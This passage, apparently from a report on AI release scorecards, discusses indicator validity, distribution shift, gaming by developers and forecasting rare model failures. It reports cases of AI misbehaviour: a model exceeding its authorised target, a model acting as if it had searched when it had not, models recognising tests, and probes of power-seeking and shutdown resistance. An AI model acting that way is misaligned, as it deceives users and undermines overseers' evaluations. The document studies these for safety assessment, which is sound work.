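An indicator that correlates with capability can still be useful for approvals. If more capable assistants draw fewer complaints, a test of ability will predict complaints, even if its designers call it a safety test. But the company shouldn't count it as separate evidence of safety. Where greater capability makes a model less safe, as with knowledge useful for weapons, giving the indicators equal weight may also do harm.

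These correlations date from 2024, and later work gives reason for caution. Wang and colleagues measured the correlation between general knowledge and the share of safe R-Judge records that a model correctly called safe. It was .85 in their first nine models but only .16 in twenty. For a score that also gave credit for catching unsafe records, it was .71. The correlation between a safety benchmark and capability can therefore depend on the models and the score used, so a company should check it again for each new generation of models.

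AgentHarm has a different weakness, which is that a model that refuses a harmful task and a model that tries but fails can get the same safety score. Wang and colleagues calculated this score as one minus the share of the task that the agent completes. The safest of the 18 models by this measure was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that labelled only 4% of R-Judge's safe records as safe. Its good score may reflect failed attempts rather than refusals, in which case a more capable successor could score much worse even if it refused just as often.

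### Comparing candidate indicators

The ratings below combine this evidence with general reasoning, because no study seems to have compared all five kinds of indicator on the same AI releases.

| Indicator | Repeats well? | Separates systems? | Same meaning for a new model? | Link to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability scores | Yes, with many items and one harness | Until saturation, which can take about a year | Often not, because of leaks and new harnesses | Indirect, and mostly through one common ability |
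| Failure rates on fixed tasks | Yes, with many tasks | Poorly once failures are rare | Yes, if anchors hold up and the model doesn't recognise the test | Plausible if the tasks resemble real use |
| Results of adversarial testing | Varies with the testers | Usually, while testers find new attacks | Only if both models face the same attacks and effort | Plausible for misuse |
| Incident counts | Poorly if incidents are rare | Poorly if incidents are rare | Only with the same definition, reporting and amount of use | Close, but the counts must come from a trial or an earlier version |
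| Process measures | Yes, with clear definitions | Poorly once everyone complies | Mostly | Largely untested |

Failure rates on realistic tasks are probably the best basis for a scorecard, but they can't distinguish between models that both score zero. OpenAI reports that in one test GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the usual safeguards, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. If the next model also scores 0%, OpenAI will need harder cases to tell which of the two is safer.

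Adversarial testing measures something capability scores don't, but the result depends on who attacks and for how long. If one group of testers broke the old assistant in five hours and another group took ten to break the new one, the new one may be harder to break, or the second group may have been less skilled. The company should have the same people attack both versions for the same number of hours, without telling them which is which.

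Incident counts need even more care. If a trial would produce four serious complaints on average, the actual count could easily be anywhere from one to eight by chance. The company also has to divide the count by the amount of use, because four complaints from 1,000 users are worse than twenty from 10,000.

Process measures record what the company did, such as whether outsiders tested the model or whether someone can switch it off quickly. Their meaning changes little from one model to the next. But a company can satisfy all of them and still release a harmful system, so they may work better as minimum requirements than as points that offset poor test results.

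## How scores lose accuracy when conditions change

A scorecard can become less accurate even if a company measures the same things in the same way every year. For example, customers may start asking different questions, or the company's AI assistant may gain access to their accounts. Statisticians use the term *distribution shift* when the cases a score is used on differ from the cases it was built or tested on.

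### Three kinds of shift

Take the app store that reviews other companies' assistants, and suppose it refuses any assistant with more than a 5% chance of causing harm.

First, the mix of cases can change. Suppose half the assistants only answer questions and 1% of these cause harm, while the other half can also make purchases and 20% of these cause harm. The card gives each kind a different total. A year later, 90% of the assistants can make purchases. Each total still corresponds to the same risk, so the store should treat any particular assistant as before, although it will now refuse 90% of them instead of half. Yet the card's AUC falls from .75 to .56, because in most pairs of one harmful and one harmless assistant, both now have the same total. The store might mistake this change in the mix of applicants for a fault in the card.

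The base rate can also change. Suppose more dishonest developers start to apply, and the share of harmful assistants rises from 2% to 6%. The card still flags 80% of the harmful assistants and 10% of the harmless ones, so its AUC is the same. But the share of flagged assistants that are harmful rises from 14% to 34%. We can update the probability for any total by using odds, the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm:

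**New odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)**

A total score that used to correspond to a 4% risk now corresponds to a risk of about 12%, so the store should refuse assistants that it would have approved a year ago.

Finally, the relation between an indicator and the outcome can change. Suppose a company lets its customer-service assistant issue refunds. People who trick the assistant can now get money, where before they got only an amusing screenshot. A low mark for resisting tricks is now much more serious than a low mark for accuracy, but the scorecard doesn't reflect this.

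| What changes | Ranking | Calibration | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of cases | AUC can rise or fall | Holds if each total means the same risk for every kind of case | Still right, but the share of refusals changes |
| Base rate | AUC stays the same | Wrong | Has to move |
| Relation to the outcome | Can get worse or even reverse | Usually wrong | Usually wrong |

### Does a sum survive change?

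Dawes wrote that a weighted total is fairly insensitive to its weights, provided no weight changes sign. Kuncel and colleagues apply this to changing conditions, arguing that a weighted sum keeps predicting well unless the right weights suddenly turn from positive to negative, which they say "has never been observed in the literature".

A scorecard can lose accuracy when conditions change even if Dawes's result holds. The flat maximum means that different weights predict about equally well in the same conditions, but the indicators themselves can become less informative. If all four indicators on the customer-service assistant's card lose half their validity, every weighted total of them also loses half its validity, even though each indicator still predicts in the same direction.

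We can use the same card to compare equal weights with fitted ones. The original validities were .5 for resistance to tricks, .3 for accuracy, and .2 each for refusing dangerous requests and avoiding made-up facts. The original ideal weights were 7:3:1:1. In the table, the validities change but the correlations between the indicators stay at .2.

| Change | Equal weights | Old ideal weights | New ideal weights |
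|---|---|---|---|
| None | .47 | .55 | .55 |
| Resistance to tricks and avoiding made-up facts swap validities | .47 | .34 | .55 |
| All validities halve | .24 | .27 | .27 |
| Resistance to tricks stops predicting | .28 | .15 | .37 |
| Resistance to tricks reverses, to −.5 | .08 | −.25 | .72 |
| Avoiding made-up facts reverses, to −.2 | .32 | .50 | .65 |

Equal weights do better than the old ideal weights when the most heavily weighted indicator fails, and worse when a minor one does. Unpredictable change does not help them on average, because a total's validity is a weighted sum of its indicators' validities. If each indicator's validity is as likely to rise as to fall by the same amount, the total's average validity stays at .47 with equal weights and .55 with the old ideal weights.

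Equal weights therefore protect well against changing conditions only if the best indicators are the most likely to weaken. On this card, resistance to tricks would have to fall from .5 to below about .32, with the other indicators unchanged, for equal weights to do better. No study seems to have made this comparison with real AI releases.

Kuncel and colleagues say nobody has produced evidence that experts do better than formulas when conditions change, though some people prefer experts because they can adapt and formulas can't. They add that jobs change less than people think. Early studies of what managers do found much the same dimensions as modern ones. Dawes similarly argues that experts would become more accurate than formulas at predicting the distant future only if formulas lost accuracy much faster, and he knew of no evidence that they do.

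The argument from stable jobs doesn't apply to AI systems, whose abilities and uses can change within months. But Kuncel and colleagues also suggest that if conditions change, experts should set new weights and let the formula add up the marks. That makes sense for a release committee, which may well know that refunds have made tricks more costly but would still weigh the marks inconsistently across cases.

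### Has a sign ever reversed?

In Burgess's parole figures, the label "hobo" was a good sign at one prison and a very bad one at another, which is arguably a reversal. But the category was narrow, and the difference was between prisons rather than over time.

Machine learning has clearer examples. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that when models learn from data with wrong labels and many irrelevant features, those that are more accurate on familiar data can be less accurate on new data. The paper proves a lower bound on the error for a simple kind of model and demonstrates the effect on artificial and real datasets.

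The relationship between two indicators can also change. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared models' accuracy with how consistently they answered reworded versions of the same question. The correlation was −.51 among smaller language models and .79 among larger ones. A company that learned from small models that more accurate models are less consistent would be wrong about large ones, though neither quantity is a deployment outcome.

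Greater capability could produce a reversal that matters more for approvals. A more capable assistant makes fewer ordinary mistakes, but it can also do more damage when someone misuses it. Here are three versions of an assistant with invented losses:

| Version | Ordinary mistakes | Misuse | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 1 | 41 |
| Second | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Third | 10 | 25 | 35 |

Harm falls as capability increases from the first version to the second, but rises as capability increases further from the second to the third. A scorecard built on early versions would therefore still add points for capability after the second version, when it should deduct them.

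Some evidence supports the rising column. In the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied, more capable models showed much more knowledge useful for making weapons. OpenAI also rated GPT-6 Astra, which is more capable than its predecessors, Critical for cyber abilities, a level above High. But these results measure what models could do, and restrictions may keep the actual harm low. So AI could plausibly produce the reversal that Kuncel and colleagues hadn't seen, but nobody has yet shown one in records of what happened after release.

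The company can avoid the problem by predicting complaints and misuse separately. Capability then has a constant sign in each prediction, and the reversal appears only when someone adds the two kinds of loss. A gate for dangerous abilities has much the same effect.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong, and found that this happened more often with more accurate models. If a company uses one model to check another, improvements in both could make the checker less likely to notice the mistakes that remain.

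### Decay in medicine and lending

Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, also supplies a model that warns hospitals when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals were already using the model when University of Michigan researchers published an independent test of it in 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The test used records from 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019.

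Epic's sepsis prediction model had an AUC of .63 among Michigan Medicine patients. Epic's documentation and other data it had reported gave .76 to .83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At the threshold the hospital chose, which was within the range Epic suggested, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and correctly gave no alert for 83% of the other stays.

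| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | about 840 | about 6,100 |
| No alert | about 1,710 | about 29,800 |

Only 12% of the alerts were right. When the model gave no alert, the patient didn't develop sepsis in 95% of stays, only slightly above the 93% rate across all stays.

The gap shouldn't all be attributed to distribution shift, because the two AUCs measure how well the model predicts two different outcomes. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis, based on billing codes. A buyer has to check which outcome a developer's figure refers to as well as how high the figure is.

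Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study in which the model's performance varied from one hospital to another. The study covered more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022, when more than half of US hospitals used the model. An AI developer that sells one assistant to a bank, a school and a clinic should expect similar variation, and a single approval may not be enough for all three.

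A score can also keep ranking cases well while its probabilities become less accurate. In 2017, Sharon Davis and colleagues reported this in seven models that predicted which patients would develop kidney injury in hospital. They built the models on one year of admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tracked their performance over the next nine years. The models ranked patients about as well as before but increasingly overestimated the risk. A hospital that checked only the AUC, which measures ranking, would have missed this.

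During the pandemic, a change in US reporting rules made a good credit record weaker evidence that someone could afford a loan. A 2020 law required lenders who let people postpone payments to keep reporting most of those accounts as up to date, so missed payments no longer always appeared in the record. The average score rose that year, even though unemployment briefly came close to 15%. Some of the improvement was real, because government payments helped people pay off debts. A lender that kept its old cut-off would have approved more people without intending to loosen its standards.

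### Accuracy on familiar and new data

A company usually has plenty of data like what it has already tested on, but little from the conditions its next customers will create. For image models, accuracy on the familiar data often predicts accuracy under the new conditions.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and tested them on familiar and new images. They plotted one accuracy against the other on a scale that spreads out values near 0% and 100%, and on many datasets the models fell almost exactly on a straight line. Among 219 models, accuracy on ImageNet photos explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on a new set that other researchers collected in the same way. The figure was 98.4% for 162 models that classified satellite images, even though the new images came from later years and each model was scored by its accuracy in its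 worst region.

Models often did considerably worse on new images than on familiar ones, but their ranking stayed about the same. So a company could use familiar data to choose the better of two models, but a model that meets a 90% pass mark on that data might score only 80% on new data.

The pattern also has exceptions. In one task, models looked for tumours in tissue samples from a hospital that hadn't supplied any of the training data and used different staining and imaging methods. Models that were 95% accurate at the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs didn't remove this variation. Training on deliberately altered images reduced it a good deal but didn't eliminate it.

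Results for language models are more mixed, and are best where the new task is close to the old one. *SHELF* (2026) ranked models that turn texts into numbers so that software can search and sort them. When the task was to identify a text's subject, the rankings on artificial data agreed fairly well with rankings on two collections of real texts. The rank correlations were .88 and .78 in an early comparison. The agreement also held in three other forms of the task.

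Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, studied whether doing well on one unfamiliar dataset predicts doing well on another. They trained two families of models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven unfamiliar datasets. A version of the OPT model scored 86.0% on one of these and 49.7% on another, where guessing gives 50%. After they removed the effect of accuracy on the familiar data, the correlation between scores on two unfamiliar datasets was sometimes positive and sometimes negative, depending on the model. The models were fairly small and the study covered only one type of task, but the result is a good reason not to rely on a single unfamiliar dataset.

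A test of the right general skill may still not predict much. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, gave 23 open models four common-sense tests and eight other tasks that seem to require common sense. They checked whether the common-sense scores improved predictions of performance on these tasks for a model family they had left out, beyond what model size and other benchmarks could predict. The scores helped most with two tasks, one about characters' false beliefs and one about whether a physical story is plausible, and hardly helped with recognising sarcasm. Corrected versions of the tests predicted no better than the originals, so removing faulty questions doesn't by itself make an indicator useful. However, some of the eight tasks had fewer than 100 questions, and all eight are tests rather than records of use.

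AI agents are closer to what companies now deploy. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in which 149 teams' agents handled industrial maintenance. Teams could see their rankings on public tasks, and the organisers also scored some teams on hidden tasks. The correlation between the two rankings was .69 for planning, among 20 teams, and −.13 for carrying out the work, among 13 teams, with a confidence interval from about −.64 to .45. The second result is too uncertain to show a reversal, but it does not support choosing an agent by its public rank either.

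### When developers aim at the score

A score can also lose accuracy because people use it. Once approval depends on an indicator, developers have a reason to raise it in whatever way is easiest, whether by improving the system or by training it on questions like those in the test.

Suppose an indicator has a validity of .5. If training for the test adds five points to every system's score, the ranking and the validity stay the same, but a pass mark of 80 now lets through systems that used to score 75. If the gains vary from one developer to the next and have nothing to do with quality, they add noise:

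**New validity = old validity / √(1 + v)**

Here v is the variance of the gains divided by the variance of the original scores. If the two variances are equal, the validity falls from .5 to .35. It can fall further, because developers whose systems are below the pass mark have the most reason to train for the test. If gains also correlate at −.5 with original scores, the validity falls to .25.

In the planning contest, teams scored an average of 11.3 points lower on the hidden tasks than on the public ones. This drop could come from training for the public tasks or from the hidden tasks being harder. The public scores also no longer separated the teams well, since 20 teams shared only eight different scores.

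Developers' response to the weights is a better argument for equal weights than unpredictable change is. Under the old ideal weights, an improvement in resistance to tricks earns seven times as many points as the same improvement in avoiding made-up facts. Developers will concentrate on resistance to tricks, so that indicator, the best one, is likely to weaken first. Equal weights remove that incentive, but developers can still go for whichever points are easiest to earn.

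Private questions that developers see only once are a more direct defence. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) tested models on private tasks, such as putting pieces of text in order. Its rankings correlated at up to .70 with those on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. Fresh questions can therefore still measure something that people notice.

### The population stability index

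Lenders often use the *population stability index* to check whether applicants' scores have changed. They divide the old scores into bands, count the share of new applicants in each band, and calculate:

**Index = sum over all bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)**

Suppose each of four bands, from the lowest scores to the highest, used to contain 25% of cases.

| Band | Old share | New share | Contribution |
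|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25% | 40% | .070 |
| Second | 25% | 30% | .009 |
| Third | 25% | 20% | .011 |
| Highest | 25% | 10% | .137 |

The total is about .23, which is a moderate change by the usual rule of thumb. An index below .10 means little change, and one above .25 means a large change.

The index doesn't show the direction of a change. If the new shares were 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% instead, so that most scores had gone up, the index would still be .23. Someone has to look at the bands to see whether the systems seem to be getting better or worse.

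The index also can't detect a change that doesn't affect the scores. When the company in the example lets its assistant issue refunds, the marks may stay the same, in which case the index will be zero. It hardly moves when the rate of a rare outcome changes. In the app store, the rise in harmful assistants from 2% to 6% increases the share that the card flags from 11.4% to 14.2%. With flagged and unflagged assistants as the two bands, the index is only .007, although the share of harmful assistants has tripled.

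With few cases, the index has the opposite problem. Even if nothing has changed, it will average roughly (k − 1) × (1/n + 1/m) by chance, where k is the number of bands and n and m are the numbers of old and new cases. A company that compares its last 20 releases with the 20 before them, using four bands, should therefore expect an index of about .30, which counts as a large change under the rule of thumb. The index is more useful when a developer has thousands of cases, as with the topics or lengths of customers' conversations.

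### Re-testing, recalibration and expiry dates

Because the index can't show whether a scorecard still works, the company also has to test systems again. Patel and colleagues propose three checks of whether a ranking holds up, each harder than the last. The first is to rank the systems on part of a test and see whether the rest gives the same order. The second is to leave out a whole type of task, for example by ranking agents on problems with cooling equipment and then testing them on pumps. The third is to keep the task but change how it is presented, by rewording the request, renaming a machine or adding irrelevant details. A system that understands the task should do about equally well on both versions.

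*SSP-Bench* (2026) treats disagreement between a familiar test and a fresh one as a reason to investigate. If the rankings differ only on certain topics, the test itself may be at fault, perhaps because it mixes several abilities. If they differ about equally everywhere, the models are more likely to have a weakness that the old questions didn't reveal.

The right correction depends on what has changed. If only the base rate has changed, the company can keep the points and use the odds formula to adjust the probability assigned to each total score. This *recalibration* requires estimating only the new base rate, but even that is hard with few releases, because two incidents in 20 releases are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 32%. Recalibration also can't fix a bad ranking. If the relation between an indicator and the outcome has changed, the company has to revise the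 weights or replace the indicator.

An approval should also have an expiry date, because a change that makes it out of date could go unnoticed. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that conditions change enough to matter. The chance of at least one such change is 26% after six months and 46% after a year. If the company accepts at most a 25% chance, approvals should last five months. The 5% is a guess, and no study seems to have tested how long an AI approval stays valid. The company can replace the guess once it has recorded how often re-tests change its decisions.

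Some events should end an approval early, such as a new version of the model, access to new tools, a new group of users, or a trick that starts to work. The company could write them down when it approves a system, much as OpenAI's governance framework requires for each model.

The company should also decide beforehand what happens if nobody finishes the re-test in time. Withdrawing an assistant that thousands of people rely on can itself do harm, so for most products a return to restricted release is probably a better default. But if the assistant has failed a gate for serious harm, the company should withdraw it until someone has fixed the problem.

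## Which deployment outcomes can be predicted

A company that re-tests its assistant every month can estimate fairly well how often the assistant will make up facts next month, but it can't usefully estimate the chance that someone will use the assistant to commit a serious crime.

### Five conditions

Repetition probably helps most, because chance averages out over many cases. Suppose each of 100,000 conversations has a 1% chance of ending in a complaint. Nobody can say which customers will complain, but the total will probably be between 940 and 1,060. (It is less certain if a single fault can spoil thousands of conversations at once.)

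The other conditions are a clear measurement, prompt feedback, stable users, and no adversary who adapts to the decision. If graders can't agree on what counts as bad advice, nobody can check a forecast of bad advice. If results take two years to arrive, the company will have replaced the system before it learns whether its forecast was right. New users may ask for things that earlier users never did, and an adversary will look for whatever the company failed to test.

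These conditions matter for formulas as well as experts. They overlap with Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition, and they affect predictability in the lens model, which is the upper limit on how accurately any weighted sum can predict the outcome. The ratings in this table are rough judgements.

| Outcome | Repetition | Clear measurement | Prompt feedback | Stable users | No adversary |
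|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Mostly |
| Refusal rates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly |
| Productivity gains | Yes | For tasks more than for finished work | Partly | No, people change how they work | Yes |
| Adoption | Few launches | Yes | Partly | No | Competitors respond |
| Misuse | Many attempts | Poor, because people hide it | Often late | No | No |
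| Rare severe harm | No | Usually, after the event | Too late | No | Sometimes |

### The Fragile Families Challenge

Outcomes that happen once to each person are hard to predict even with very good data. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest that tested this with data from a study of children born in large US cities around 2000. Researchers had interviewed the families at the child's birth and at ages 1, 3, 5 and 9, and collected 12,942 variables on 4,242 families.

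Teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades, the child's perseverance, eviction, material hardship, whether the main caregiver lost a job, and whether the caregiver took part in job training. They received the outcomes for half of the families to build their models. The organisers withheld the outcomes for the other half and used some of them for the final scores.

The contest received valid entries from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning. The organisers scored them by R², the share of the variation in the outcome that a prediction explains. A score of 0 is no better than predicting the average for every family, and 1 is perfect. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. For calibrated predictions, these scores correspond to validities of about .45 and .22.

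Salganik and colleagues compared the entries with a regression on only four variables. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born. The fourth was the same outcome, or something close to it, when the child was 9. This model was only slightly worse than the best entry and better than many of the others.

The choice of method made little difference. For every outcome, even the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth. All the teams made large errors on the same few families, usually those far from the average.

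R² can make predictions of rare events look worse than they are, and *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* warns against comparing it across outcomes that are not equally common. About 6% of the families in the training data had been evicted. Suppose a model puts a fifth of families in a group with a 17% risk and the rest in a group with a risk of just over 3%. Its R² is only about 0.05, even though the first group has five times the risk of the second. This grouping would help a charity decide where to offer advice, but five out of six families in the high-risk group would not be evicted.

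Other studies give mixed results. In *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* (2026), the best algorithm for predicting how long people live had an R² of 0.013. But *Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025) used essays by people born in Britain in 1958, and predicted those outcomes about as well as genetic data or expert assessments did, or better. So richer data may help with some outcomes, although that study covers a single generation in one country.

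Predicting whether one release will cause a serious incident is hard for the same reason as predicting whether one family will be evicted, because each is a single event. Predicting the error rate over a million conversations is much easier, so companies should design their scorecards to predict rates where they can.

### The case against predicting what individuals will do

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue that institutions should generally not use machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. They call this practice "predictive optimization". They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and studied eight in detail, including tools for bail and hiring.

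"Against Predictive Optimization" argues that seven objections apply to all eight of the predictive systems it examines, and that together they make such systems illegitimate unless the developer can show how the system avoids these flaws. The last column of the table covers whether each objection also applies to AI releases.

| Objection | Example with people | AI releases |
|---|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A school offers help to a student who is leaving only because of a move to another city | Applies, since repairing a fault may be better than refusing the system |
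| The measured outcome isn't the one that matters | Arrests stand in for crimes | Applies, since complaints stand in for harm |
| Conditions differ from those in the data | Some courts use a tool built where violent reoffending was over ten times as common | Applies |
| Individual outcomes are hard to predict | A bail tool with 137 features did about as well as a formula with two | Applies to single incidents more than to rates |
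| Errors fall unequally on different groups | A tool wrongly labels more people in one group as dangerous | Applies to users if a system works worse for some of them |
| People need a way to contest decisions, which reduces the savings | A rejected applicant can't find out why | Matters less, because a developer can fix a system and submit it again |
| People change their behaviour to get a better score | Families move to a neighbourhood that the formula favours | Applies strongly |

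Kleinberg and colleagues defend prediction with the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella. This requires only a forecast of rain, because taking an umbrella doesn't change the weather. If many policy problems are like this, good predictions are enough. Wang and colleagues reply that they found no such problem among their examples. Setting a higher bail amount, for instance, can itself make a person more likely to reoffend.

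Releasing an AI assistant hardly changes how often it gets ordinary questions wrong, so forecasting its error rate is a bit like forecasting the weather. Release does affect misuse, because it gives people a reason to look for ways to abuse the assistant.

Another defence is that the alternatives are also bad. Johnson and Zhang, whom Wang and colleagues discuss, point out that officials often write rules with vague goals and never test whether the rules achieve them. Human decisions can also be inconsistent and biased. Wang and colleagues answer that officials could test their rules, and that simple formulas often predict about as well as machine learning. Their answer leaves room for a scorecard that uses a short, public formula and is checked against outcomes.

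The debate has since moved towards the effects of decisions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) recasts prediction problems as questions about interventions. Its many co-authors include Salganik and all four critics.

A deployment scorecard falls outside the critics' definition because it judges a product and needn't use machine learning. Their strongest moral objection, that applicants are judged by what similar people did, is also much weaker here because an AI system has no obvious claim to be treated differently. A company can also run the same system a million times before deciding whether to deploy it, whereas someone predicting how a child's life will turn out can't repeat the childhood. Most of the practical objections still apply, and whoever uses the prediction should still have to show that it works.

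### Errors and refusals in ordinary use

The best evidence on predicting how an AI system will behave after release comes from OpenAI. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, uses tests built from real conversations with earlier models.

1. They drew a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying information removed, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
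2. The new model wrote the next reply.
3. An automated audit looked for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Another model graded the replies for each known kind, such as forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about tools. The share of bad replies became the forecast.
5. After the release, the same graders measured the rate in real conversations.

The study tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. Across 60 forecasts for three releases, predicted and actual rates correlated at .91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

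That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour were around a hundred times as common as others. A forecast could get a high correlation just by ranking common problems above rare ones. A better test is whether the method predicts rates better than assuming they won't change. For GPT-5.4, the method's forecast was closer to the actual rate than the previous rate was for 11 of the 20 kinds, but it was no better overall.

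The simulation was more useful when rates of misbehaviour changed. For GPT-5.4, it beat the no-change forecast on 8 of 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. For 13 such changes across the releases, it predicted the direction correctly 12 times, while OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, were right 7 times.

Williams and colleagues greatly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had carried out a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how tools behaved. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

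The simulated conversations also looked much more like real use than traditional tests did. GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of both real and simulated conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of traditional tests. A model is therefore less likely to behave well in the simulations only because it recognises a test.

Outsiders can't easily repeat the study because they generally have no access to private conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges. Williams and colleagues therefore tried WildChat, a public collection of older conversations. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the forecasts correctly identified which of two models behaved better 64% of the time. A small company without its own records could start with WildChat.

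These results make error rates suitable for a scorecard, at least for chat products with plenty of recent traffic. Refusal rates should be similarly predictable, although the study measured how often models produced content they should have refused, not how often they refused needlessly. It also used the same graders before and after release, so good agreement shows only that the measured behaviour stayed the same, not that the graders caught everything harmful or that users suffered less.

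### Productivity and adoption

Predicting what an assistant will write is easier than predicting what people will achieve with it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched developers who started using AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier.

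| Measure | Increase after adopting all three kinds of AI tool |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Software releases | 30% |

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a release takes ten hours of work, with 3.6 spent writing code and 6.4 spent reviewing, testing and deciding what to build. If AI makes writing code 2.8 times as fast, the total falls to 7.7 hours, which allows 30% more releases in the same time. Even if writing code took no time, the developer could produce only 56% more releases. Demirer and colleagues' own model also implies that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort at later stages.

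Demirer and colleagues' study wasn't randomised, so some developers may have adopted the tools just as they were about to take on more work. The researchers checked trends before adoption and found no sign of this. They also cite a randomised trial in which AI tools made experienced developers 19% slower, and other studies that found gains of 35% to 40%. Because results vary this much, a gain in one workplace may not carry over to another.

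Adoption is even harder to predict because it depends on habits, competitors and whether people hear about a product. Demirer and colleagues studied four large app marketplaces and found that more new apps had appeared overall since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any of the four. A growing share of new apps attracted hardly any users. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may need more time to find them.

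### The rule of three

When a failure is rare, a company may see none in testing. The formula for the 95% upper limit after n independent clean trials, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), has a simpler approximation. The limit is the failure rate p at which the chance of no failures, (1 − p)ⁿ, is 5%:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3**

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives the *rule of three*:

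**Upper limit ≈ 3 / n**

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit | Failures this allows in a billion similar uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

A test of 3,000 trials with no failures can't distinguish a system that would never fail in a billion uses from one that would fail a million times. If the graders notice only half of all failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n, where n is the number of trials. The limit doesn't apply if real users do things that the test never included.

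### Forecasting rare language model behaviours

A company can learn more from a test with no failures if it measures how close each question came to causing one. A model may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and answer it the next time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance that a question produces the unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*.

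They estimate this probability for every question in a test, take the ten highest, and extrapolate to larger numbers of questions. The extrapolation relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one question in n exceeds, their method assumes that for large n:

**−ln Q(n) = c / nᵏ**

The test supplies the constants c and k. Here is an invented example in which the exponent halves each time n grows tenfold:

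| n | Elicitation probability exceeded by one question in n |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

A company that asked 1,000 questions once each would almost certainly see no failures. By the rule of three, it could then conclude only that the failure rate was below about 300 in 100,000 uses. The extrapolation is far more informative, predicting an average of about 0.6 failures in 100,000 uses and a roughly 43% chance of at least one.

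Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests, written by a language model, for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true elicitation probability, compared with 72% across all test sizes. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the requests.

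Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate. A smaller and more realistic test sampled many complete answers and checked them for a key word. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst question would produce that word more than half the time. It also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist shutdown, though a model's answers may not match its actions.

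The method can predict some rare failures, but only if the new questions resemble the old ones. Jones and colleagues didn't test attackers who change their questions in response to the model's answers. They also had at most a few hundred thousand uses to check against, so a forecast for a billion uses would go well beyond the evidence. Williams and colleagues' simulations have a similar limitation, because a million simulated conversations will probably not include a failure that happens once in ten million.

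### Misuse

To predict serious misuse, a company would have to know how many people will try it, what they will try, and how much the system will help them. The last is the easiest to study, but test scores can be a poor guide even to that.

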